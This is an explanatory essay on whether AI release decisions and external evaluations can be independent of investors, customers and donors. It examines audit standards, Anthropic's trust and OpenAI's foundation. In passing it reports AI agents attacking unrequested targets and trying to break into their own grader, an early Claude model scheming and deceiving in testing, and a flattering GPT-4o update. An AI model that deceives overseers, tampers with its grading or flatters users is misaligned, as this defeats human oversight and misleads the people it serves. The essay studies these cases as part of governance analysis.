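# Can the Deployment and Review of AI Systems Be Separated from the Interests of Their Funders?

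## How funding reaches an AI system's release and its review

Before a new AI system reaches the public, the company that developed it decides whether, when and to whom to release it, and with what safeguards and settings (the deployment decision). Someone also examines what the system does, or how its developer works, and reports a finding (a review). Both depend on money that often comes from people who stand to gain or lose from the result. A funder is anyone whose money a developer or reviewer depends on, whether an investor, a customer, an advertiser, a donor or a government.

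In the United States, the decision to deploy an AI system belongs largely to its developer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quoted a White House official on companies worried by their own progress: "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models." Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, and that keeping control of a model depends partly on their willingness to hold it back. A careful review may therefore have no effect on a release, and a developer can shelve a model that every reviewer passed. But OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says outside testing has shaped some of its deployment decisions. A funder's interests can affect a release through pressure on the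 executives who decide, or through the findings those executives read.

Investors have the clearest stake, because an earlier release brings in revenue and market share sooner and a favourable report supports the value of their holding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a handful of companies competing for customers and investors' money, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Investors can also benefit from caution. An investor who plans to hold for ten years loses heavily if a model causes a disaster in the first year, and Amodei argues that recruits, and sometimes customers, reward careful companies.

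Customers want capable systems early and at low prices. A favourable review helps a customer justify the purchase to its board, but the customer also bears some of the harm if the review is wrong. Advertisers pay for attention, so they gain from a wide release and from settings that keep people talking to the system.

Donors matter mostly on the reviewers' side, because many evaluators are charities. A donor may own shares in the company under review, or may have given because they believe AI is dangerous, in which case an alarming report would suit them better. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that in 2025 it drew 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*,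 Bak-Coleman (2026) regards such ties as evidence that the field is deeply intertwined with the industry it examines.

Public money does not remove the problem of interest, because governments buy AI systems, want their national industry to lead, and run testing bodies of their own. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The developer is also a funder whenever it chooses and pays its own reviewer, an arrangement called developer-pays.

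### Kinds of review

The developer's own staff do the internal testing, and they see the most and depend on the company most directly. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests the system. OpenAI's version includes independent tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. An audit has the narrower aim of checking a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, usually with non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent third parties should carry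 out such audits, under safeguards that established audit regimes already use, such as a cooling-off period before staff move between auditor and client.

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluator can watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions that govern them, and speak directly to staff. One organisation can fill several reviewing roles, and readers can't tell from labels such as "embedded evaluator" who pays for the work.

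### Five points at which influence can enter

Someone can influence a review by choosing the reviewer, paying it, granting it access, controlling what it publishes, or deciding what happens as a result of its findings. In a hypothetical case that involves all five, a developer called Larkfield plans to release a model in six weeks, and a large customer has made its contract depend on that date. Larkfield wants an outside firm to test whether users can talk the model out of refusing to help with cyberattacks.

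Larkfield begins by choosing a firm to test the model. One bidder would have experienced people attack the model for a month, while another would run a library of automated prompts and finish in ten days. Larkfield takes the quicker bid because of its deadline, and that choice determines much of what the test can find. When a company deliberately looks for the most lenient examiner, the practice is called "evaluator shopping". To prevent it, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, The Decoder reported.

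The firm's fee is fixed and doesn't depend on what it finds. That meets one of the terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of twelve evaluation organisations, which rules out any reward contingent on the findings. But the firm would also like the contract for Larkfield's next model, and one of its testers would like to work at Larkfield. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives a satirical example of how such hopes can matter: a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation, and the evaluator fears losing both the job and any future invitation if the report is unenthusiastic. The satire is aimed at AEF-1, a standard that the Forum issued in December 2025 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's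 employment check overlooks pending job offers. The Forum's letter does address the wider worry, asking for funding mechanisms that would leave evaluators confident of their income after an unflattering report.

Larkfield then gives the firm access to the model, but with a usage cap that the firm must share with other testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often work under this restriction in the days before a release. The firm had planned 3,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards but manages only 300. Suppose the safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 95% for 3,000 attempts and about 26% for 300. The cap therefore makes it likely that the firm will see no failures, even though nobody has altered the data.

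The firm is lucky and sees one failure. Its contract gives Larkfield thirty days to read the draft and remove details that would help attackers. Larkfield cuts the description of the method, which is defensible, but the passage also showed how little skill the method took. The report appears after the launch. The power to decide what a review says in public, or to delay it, is called editorial control. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought considerable editorial control over outside evaluators, arguing that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

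Finally, someone has to decide how the finding affects the release. Larkfield's head of product reads the full version a week before the deadline, but a repair would take three weeks. No law or contract obliges the company to wait, so it releases the model and plans to patch it later. The Torchbearer Community, a group critical of present evaluation regimes, argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has a duty to act on it.

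### Why bias needs no bad faith

Nobody at Larkfield or the testing firm lied. The choice of questions, thresholds and wording was enough.

The choice of questions comes first because a test's results cover only what it measures. Curi notes that some existing evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models by their scores in coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many of them leave out how often a model writes insecure software. Such a test may measure coding skill accurately and still favour the seller.

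Whether a model passes a test depends partly on where the threshold is set. One failure in 300 attempts is a rate of 0.33%, so the model passes if Larkfield accepts anything under 1% and fails if the limit is 0.1%. There is seldom a natural place to set the threshold. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from the time of an earlier generation of models, an evaluator who was still helping to draft standards set the threshold for danger at the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. That was a judgment, and a reasonable person could have set the threshold higher or lower.

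Wording does the rest. "The safeguards held in 99.7% of attempts" and "the testers defeated the safeguards within ten days" describe the same result. A writer who likes the client, or merely expects to meet the client again, may choose the gentler sentence without noticing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, fears this for embedded evaluators in particular. They get a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends, Chiodo told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

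### The counterfactual test

A finding or decision is *decoupled* from a funder if it would have been the same had the funder's interest been the opposite. Let F₊ be the finding when the funder gains from good news, and F₋ the finding when the same funder gains from bad news, with the AI system itself unchanged. The finding is decoupled if F₊ = F₋. The definition does not refer to the reviewer's honesty or fee, because an honest reviewer can still produce a slanted finding, and a large fee does not always bias one.

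Suppose instead that the customer's contract had penalized delivery before the spring, and Larkfield had wanted grounds to wait. It would have had good reason to hire the human attackers, lift the cap and set the limit at 0.1%, and the system would probably have failed. The actual finding was therefore not decoupled from Larkfield's interest, although every figure in it was true. A decoupled finding can still be wrong, since an incompetent tester may give any client the same wrong answer.

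No one can repeat an audit with the same auditors, no memory of the first attempt and a client who hopes for the opposite result, so there is no second finding to compare with the first. Researchers can sometimes make such a comparison with an AI model. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the user, and found that answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies tended to be more cautious, though the effects were small on average. A deployment decision is as hard to interpret as an audit. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That is some evidence that the mission can outweigh commercial interest, but by Amodei's own argument caution can also attract recruits and customers, so a costly delay may still serve the company's interest.

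People therefore rely on substitutes. One is structure, meaning rules about who may own, choose, pay or dismiss a reviewer. Such rules can close a known route of influence, but they cannot show that no other route is open. Another is disclosure. Readers of a disclosure, such as Transluce's percentages, learn that a tie exists but must guess its effect. Replication comes closest to the counterfactual, because a second reviewer with a different funder repeats the work and the two results can be compared. In its letter, the Forum leans toward replication when it asks developers to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. But the second reviewer needs an unchanged model and the same access as the first, and the developer controls that access.

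The same difficulty explains an old distinction in financial auditing. *Independence in fact* is freedom from influence on the judgment itself, while *independence in appearance* depends on whether a reasonable outsider would believe the judgment is free from influence. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a reviewer, whether or not it does. It immediately damages independence in appearance but may leave independence in fact intact. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's software agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. This partly addresses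 independence in fact, but an outsider might still have doubts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from reviewing Anthropic, given the social ties to AI companies that METR discloses among its staff.

Nobody can directly inspect whether a reviewer is independent, so rules have to rely largely on whether the reviewer appears to be. Strict rules exclude some experts, because many of the people who understand these systems best own shares in the companies that make them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

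### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

Until the Hugging Face attack in 2026, this was mostly a specialists' concern. OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. In September, Amodei (2026) cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a reason to slow AI development, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators who could check its conduct. By mid-October a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access there, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's programme, announced in November, brought in staff from four outside organisations, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*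 (2026) said it fell far short of the promise.

Governments acted in the same months. Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor had signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all signatories of a voluntary accord with the White House, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company.

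## The view that company structure can shield deployment decisions

An honest review has little effect if financial pressure keeps executives from acting on it. Some developers therefore try to structure the company so that its funders do not control what it releases.

Investors influence a company mainly by electing its directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. A company can sell investors shares with too few votes to elect directors, and let people who own no stock choose them instead. Its charter can name a public purpose, so that directors can hold back a profitable model without neglecting their duties. Investors who buy shares on those terms have little reason to complain later. Unlike outside testers, directors can demand any company document and stop a launch immediately. If their seats don't depend on investors, their decisions should be independent of what investors want.

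How well this works depends on what each device does to an actual release, and on who can undo it.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for businesses that pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, states that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

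Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. By the same reasoning, such directors may turn down the revenue from releasing an AI system early.

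The law permits directors to show restraint but doesn't require it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a careless release can't bring that claim. If the board agrees, holders of a majority of the voting stock can also end the company's public benefit corporation status, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

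The purpose stated in Anthropic's charter is loose. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which the company soon replaced with the present wording about long-term benefit. It is hard to think of a release that either version would plainly forbid. Investors may still take the status seriously. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the stock because of it, which they would have reason to do only if they thought the promise could cost the company money.

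### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation's directors may consider the public interest, but they still answer to the stockholders who elect them. Anthropic therefore created Class T stock, which pays no dividends and lets its holder elect and remove certain directors. A trust holds the stock and has seats for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

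The trustees' power grew in stages until they could elect four of the seven directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic says the trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. In October 2026, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that this group looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

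Executives, not the trustees, decide on releases. The trustees elect directors, who supervise the executives. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the company's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They do advise the board, and the charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If a trustee thought a model unsafe, the trust would have to persuade the directors it had elected or replace them before launch.

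For much of 2026, the trust did not even hold its majority on the board. One of its four directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

The share offering in November changed who elects the directors the trust doesn't choose. Before it, common stockholders elected two directors (Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president) and investors with preferred stock elected one. The trust still elects a majority, but a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, now carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the remaining directors. Public stockholders share the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s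 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Outside investors therefore can't normally elect any directors.

That is a stronger shield against outside investors than Anthropic had as a private company, and it should last beyond the founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, and Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer could not replace all the directors in one vote. Investors regain some influence if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, because its votes then follow the split among public stockholders.

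But the founders are investors too. Lichtenberg estimates that they hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. At the offering price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal financial motive, though a higher share price would also make their gifts larger. The structure moves power from one group with money at stake to another, and the case for trusting the second group rests on its commitment to the mission.

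It is also unclear how secure the trust is. Lawyers who worked on it wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no supermajority override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A Wall Street Journal article carried in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also complained of this secrecy days before the filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees, which would mean that the people best placed to undo the trust now work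 at the company.

No arrangement of share classes removes the financial pressure to deploy, because investors without votes can still set conditions on their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Executives who hold back a model for six months give up revenue that would count toward such a target. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which could absorb some delay, but also estimates that the company has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing.

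### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the stock, slightly less than Microsoft. It also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

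The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to block the change. They let it proceed on terms that directly address releases. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors were not on the company's board, and it must notify the attorneys general of major governance changes.

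On paper this is a stronger protection than Anthropic's trust, because it gives a named body power over a particular release and lets public officials enforce the terms. Its weak point is the choice of directors. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who would judge a launch for the Foundation also share responsibility for the company's results. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that Altman had selected the current board and that its members were unlikely to do anything drastic soon. But Fried thinks they are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and less friendly successors might actually use the power.

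Nobody outside knows whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had, saying that its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee would dare to stop a launch if it needed to.

### Internal audit

Directors can refuse a launch only if they learn what is wrong with it, and most of what they hear comes from the executives who want to launch. Internal audit is a standard remedy in banks and listed companies. The auditors are employees or contractors, but their head reports to the board rather than to the managers they audit, and the board approves the annual audit plan.

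Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what an internal audit team could examine at an AI developer. The team could test the model itself, for example by checking whether the filters that block dangerous answers withstand attack. These tests give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists, can delay launches, and go out of date quickly as people find new attacks. The team could instead inspect the surrounding systems, such as controls on who can access an unreleased model. Or it could examine governance, such as who may approve a release, who may override an objection, and whether testers' warnings reach the board. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer because lines of authority change less often than models do.

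Governance is also where an auditor could best protect a deployment decision. If a company's testers object to a release and the head of product launches anyway, an auditor can establish from internal records whether that executive had the authority to overrule them and whether the directors heard about it. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside assurance covers these questions. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers that sign it to assign responsibility for assuring the board that they handle severe risks adequately, but lets them choose who does this.

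Internal auditors can inform the board but can't stop a release, and the board can replace the chief auditor or cut their budget. They depend on the company for their salaries, so they need protection from dismissal. OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 made that need more pressing. Hiring an outside firm for the whole job would give more independence, but Gomez and colleagues warn that it would also expose more secrets. They see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor on staff and outside specialists.

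### Safety frameworks and their exits

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. A rule written before anyone knows which launch it will affect is harder to change to suit that launch. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

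Companies can change the frameworks they write. At Anthropic, executives propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the binding pause with non-binding roadmaps and regular risk reports, arguing that a halt by one developer would leave the lead to less careful rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm.

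Both companies have a serious argument, since a pause that rivals ignore may protect nobody. But this kind of exit makes one developer's caution depend on its competitors, which have investors of their own. A 2025 California law makes it harder to retreat quietly. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days, though they remain free to make the change.

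### Four tests

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The decision went against the interests of Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, and of employees who were about to sell stock at a valuation of $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

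No release was at stake, and a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to worries about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about deployment decisions, but it is strong evidence that a board can lose control while holding every legal power it needs. The board gave way because investors and staff could take the company's value elsewhere, and Anthropic's trustees would be no better able to stop people from leaving. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

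OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 did concern a release. The company updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found it absurdly flattering, even about bad ideas. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had felt beforehand that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and users in trials liked the new version, so it went ahead. The launch served the interest of a business that lives on its users' approval. (ChatGPT carried no advertising then.)

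OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The trials' short-term results had favoured the update, but by then public ridicule had given the company a commercial reason to withdraw it. Its safety committee already had the power to delay releases, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the committee played a part. The company had no specific test for flattery at the time, and afterwards said that it would treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

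In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview from the start, offering it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's ability to break into computer systems. The research group Epoch AI later confirmed a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better it was in practice at finding them.

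Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, so the restriction cost its investors something. But computing capacity was scarce, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. The first organisations with access included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which had invested in Anthropic. The delay was also short. In June the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These facts are consistent with real caution, but also with a company that could afford to wait two months. No public evidence shows that the trust's existence led to the restriction.

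Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, openly demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen them. The government then told its agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors.

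This is the best evidence of the four that a developer can defy someone who pays it. Anthropic would presumably have kept the same two prohibitions if the Pentagon had wanted stricter limits, so the decision looks decoupled from that customer. It was less clearly decoupled from its other customers, since the contract was worth less than 2% of the company's annualized revenue at the time and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart after the refusal. The chief executive led the resistance in public, and there is no public record of the trust or the board compelling it. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from obtaining AI.

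Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told ABC News that the real test of Anthropic's structure would come when the public benefit became costly. The Pentagon case was a partial test, since Anthropic accepted a cost, but it was privately held at the time and its founders agreed with the decision. Nobody has yet seen the trust's directors hold back a model that the founders wanted to release.

### Whether a finding can stop a release

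In three of these cases, people inside the company made the decisive judgment, and with GPT-4o, users applied the pressure after the launch. There appears to be no public example of an outside reviewer's finding alone stopping or delaying a release.

The closest example of an outside evaluator holding back a release is probably Claude Opus 4. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic changed how it trained the model and released a later version that May. But the company said its own testers had found similar problems, and there is no sign that the launch date moved. Apollo's advice may have strengthened a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway. OpenAI says outside tests have shaped some of its releases, but that could mean it added safeguards without changing the schedule.

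Findings have had more effect when they were legally enforceable. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority concluded that ChatGPT was probably handling personal data unlawfully and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about four weeks. The authority had no deeper evidence than a good evaluator might gather, but it could impose fines.

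A developer could give outside findings similar force through its own rules. For example, an adverse report could suspend a launch until the directors vote to override it and publish their reasons. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to this, since it may halt a release based on an outsider's report. But it is not required to act on the report, and neither the attorneys general's terms nor anything Anthropic has published requires directors to do so.

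## The view that auditors paid by the developer can be independent

If an adverse report could suspend a launch, a developer would have even more reason to want a friendly reviewer, and the developer usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Many people who work on AI auditing accept that arrangement, at least for now, and think good rules can protect an auditor's judgment even when the developer pays.

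### The case for letting the developer pay

Listed companies pay the accounting firms that check their books, and investors still rely on the results. US law restricts this arrangement. A committee of directors from outside management hires the auditor, the fee cannot depend on the outcome, and the lead partner must hand over the account after five years. In 2002 Congress created an oversight board to inspect the firms' work. The firms also have a commercial reason to be strict, because a clean opinion helps the client only if investors believe it.

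AI developers have the money and the access that a reviewer needs. Serious tests of a leading model take a lot of computing power, and only the developer can open its training records or let its staff speak freely. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already show secrets, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. The paper favours a mix of commercial and non-profit auditors over relying entirely on governments for the expertise and speed the work requires.

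The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, made a more cautious case. It argued that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and fill gaps in expertise. But it recommended them only "where appropriate", which leaves developers much discretion.

AI auditors lack some advantages that accountants have. Accountants check figures against detailed rules that the client didn't write, whereas an AI auditor may have to work out what counts as dangerous during the audit. A large accounting firm has hundreds of clients and can afford to lose one. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so an auditor that offends one of them may lose a large part of its market.

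### Assurance levels and limits on dependence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 authors, sets out a detailed plan for such a system. Auditors would check a developer's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, partly because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

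The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence a reader can place in them. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The best existing reviews reach this level, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all developers of highly capable models. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends that the leading developers reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and considers risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, would require progressively less trust in the company, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

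These levels measure how far a finding depends on trusting the company's statements, not on its payments, but the two are connected. A client can sway a paid auditor most easily where the evidence is thin and the auditor has to rely on judgment. An auditor who has read the training records will find it harder to justify a lenient conclusion that the records contradict.

The plan would also set cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company like Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with six weeks to launch, to pick the bidder with the easiest test.

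Accountants also limit how far a firm may depend on one client's fees, and AI auditors would struggle to meet such a limit with so few clients. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra checks on a firm's work if one listed client provides more than 15% of its total fees for two years running, and the firm must normally resign after five years. If an AI auditor worked only for the six developers that signed the White House accord, each would provide an average of 16.7% of its fees, so at least one would always exceed the threshold.

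To stay under such a limit, the auditor needs other income. It can belong to a large consultancy, which probably does other business with the same developers, or it can take donations, which bring in the donors' interests. Anthropic's first two embedded evaluators were Accenture, a large consultancy, and METR, which takes donations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on alternatives to having clients pay their auditors, and it has an appendix on the risks of that arrangement. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

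Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a commercial testing and certification company. One critic, Maurice Chiodo, who warned that embedded evaluators grow too friendly with their hosts, has also audited AI companies and may compete for the same work. People who sell audits have a reason to prefer rules that favour the kind of audit they offer, though this doesn't make either side wrong.

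### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, has the more modest aim of judging whether a single evaluation was independent. The evaluator completes a checklist about the conditions of the work, and readers can compare the checklist with the published findings.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." This rules out a testing firm that the developer owns. An ordinary fee doesn't seem to count as control, so the developer can apparently pay the evaluator. It is less clear how the clause applies to a separately owned firm that would close without the developer's fees, because it doesn't specify what share of revenue would amount to control.

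Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor, as well as equity stakes, including those that competitors hold in the evaluator. A team with many such ties could satisfy this part of the standard by listing them all.

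AEF-1 covers publication by requiring that evaluators be free to decide how to present their results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists this freedom alongside control over the scope and methods of the work. According to the paper, the standard also requires, at a minimum, freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and enough time and computing for exploratory tests. Larkfield's usage cap would probably have violated the last of these requirements. Including it is a strength of the standard, because a developer can influence a finding by limiting the resources for testing, even if it never mentions money.

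The evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. AEF-1's authors include staff of Transluce, METR, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that all four organisations were founding members of the Forum and that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The Forum names three early adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Professions often write their own standards, and these authors know from experience how developers restrict a test, but they also had reason to avoid rules their own organisations would fail.

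### The Forum's five conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter of 18 September 2026, which sets five minimum conditions for embedding outside evaluators in a company. More than a hundred people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The evaluator must be independent of the company. Developers may not own or govern it, it may not do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on its findings. It must keep full editorial control and both disclose and mitigate any conflicts of interest. AEF-1's clause on conflicts requires only disclosure.

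Developers must also give access to several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators must disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak to the developer's board without going through management. Developers may redact findings only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.

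Another condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on funding even after an unflattering report. The last condition is that they have the same access as a highly privileged employee, including entry to the same physical spaces and private conversations with staff.

None of these terms forbids the developer from paying the evaluator. The ban on other significant business may be the most important financial term, since a company can punish an evaluator by withdrawing unrelated work. The redaction rule allows more redaction than it appears to, because an AI company could describe almost any informative fact about how it trains its models as intellectual property.

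### Accenture at Anthropic

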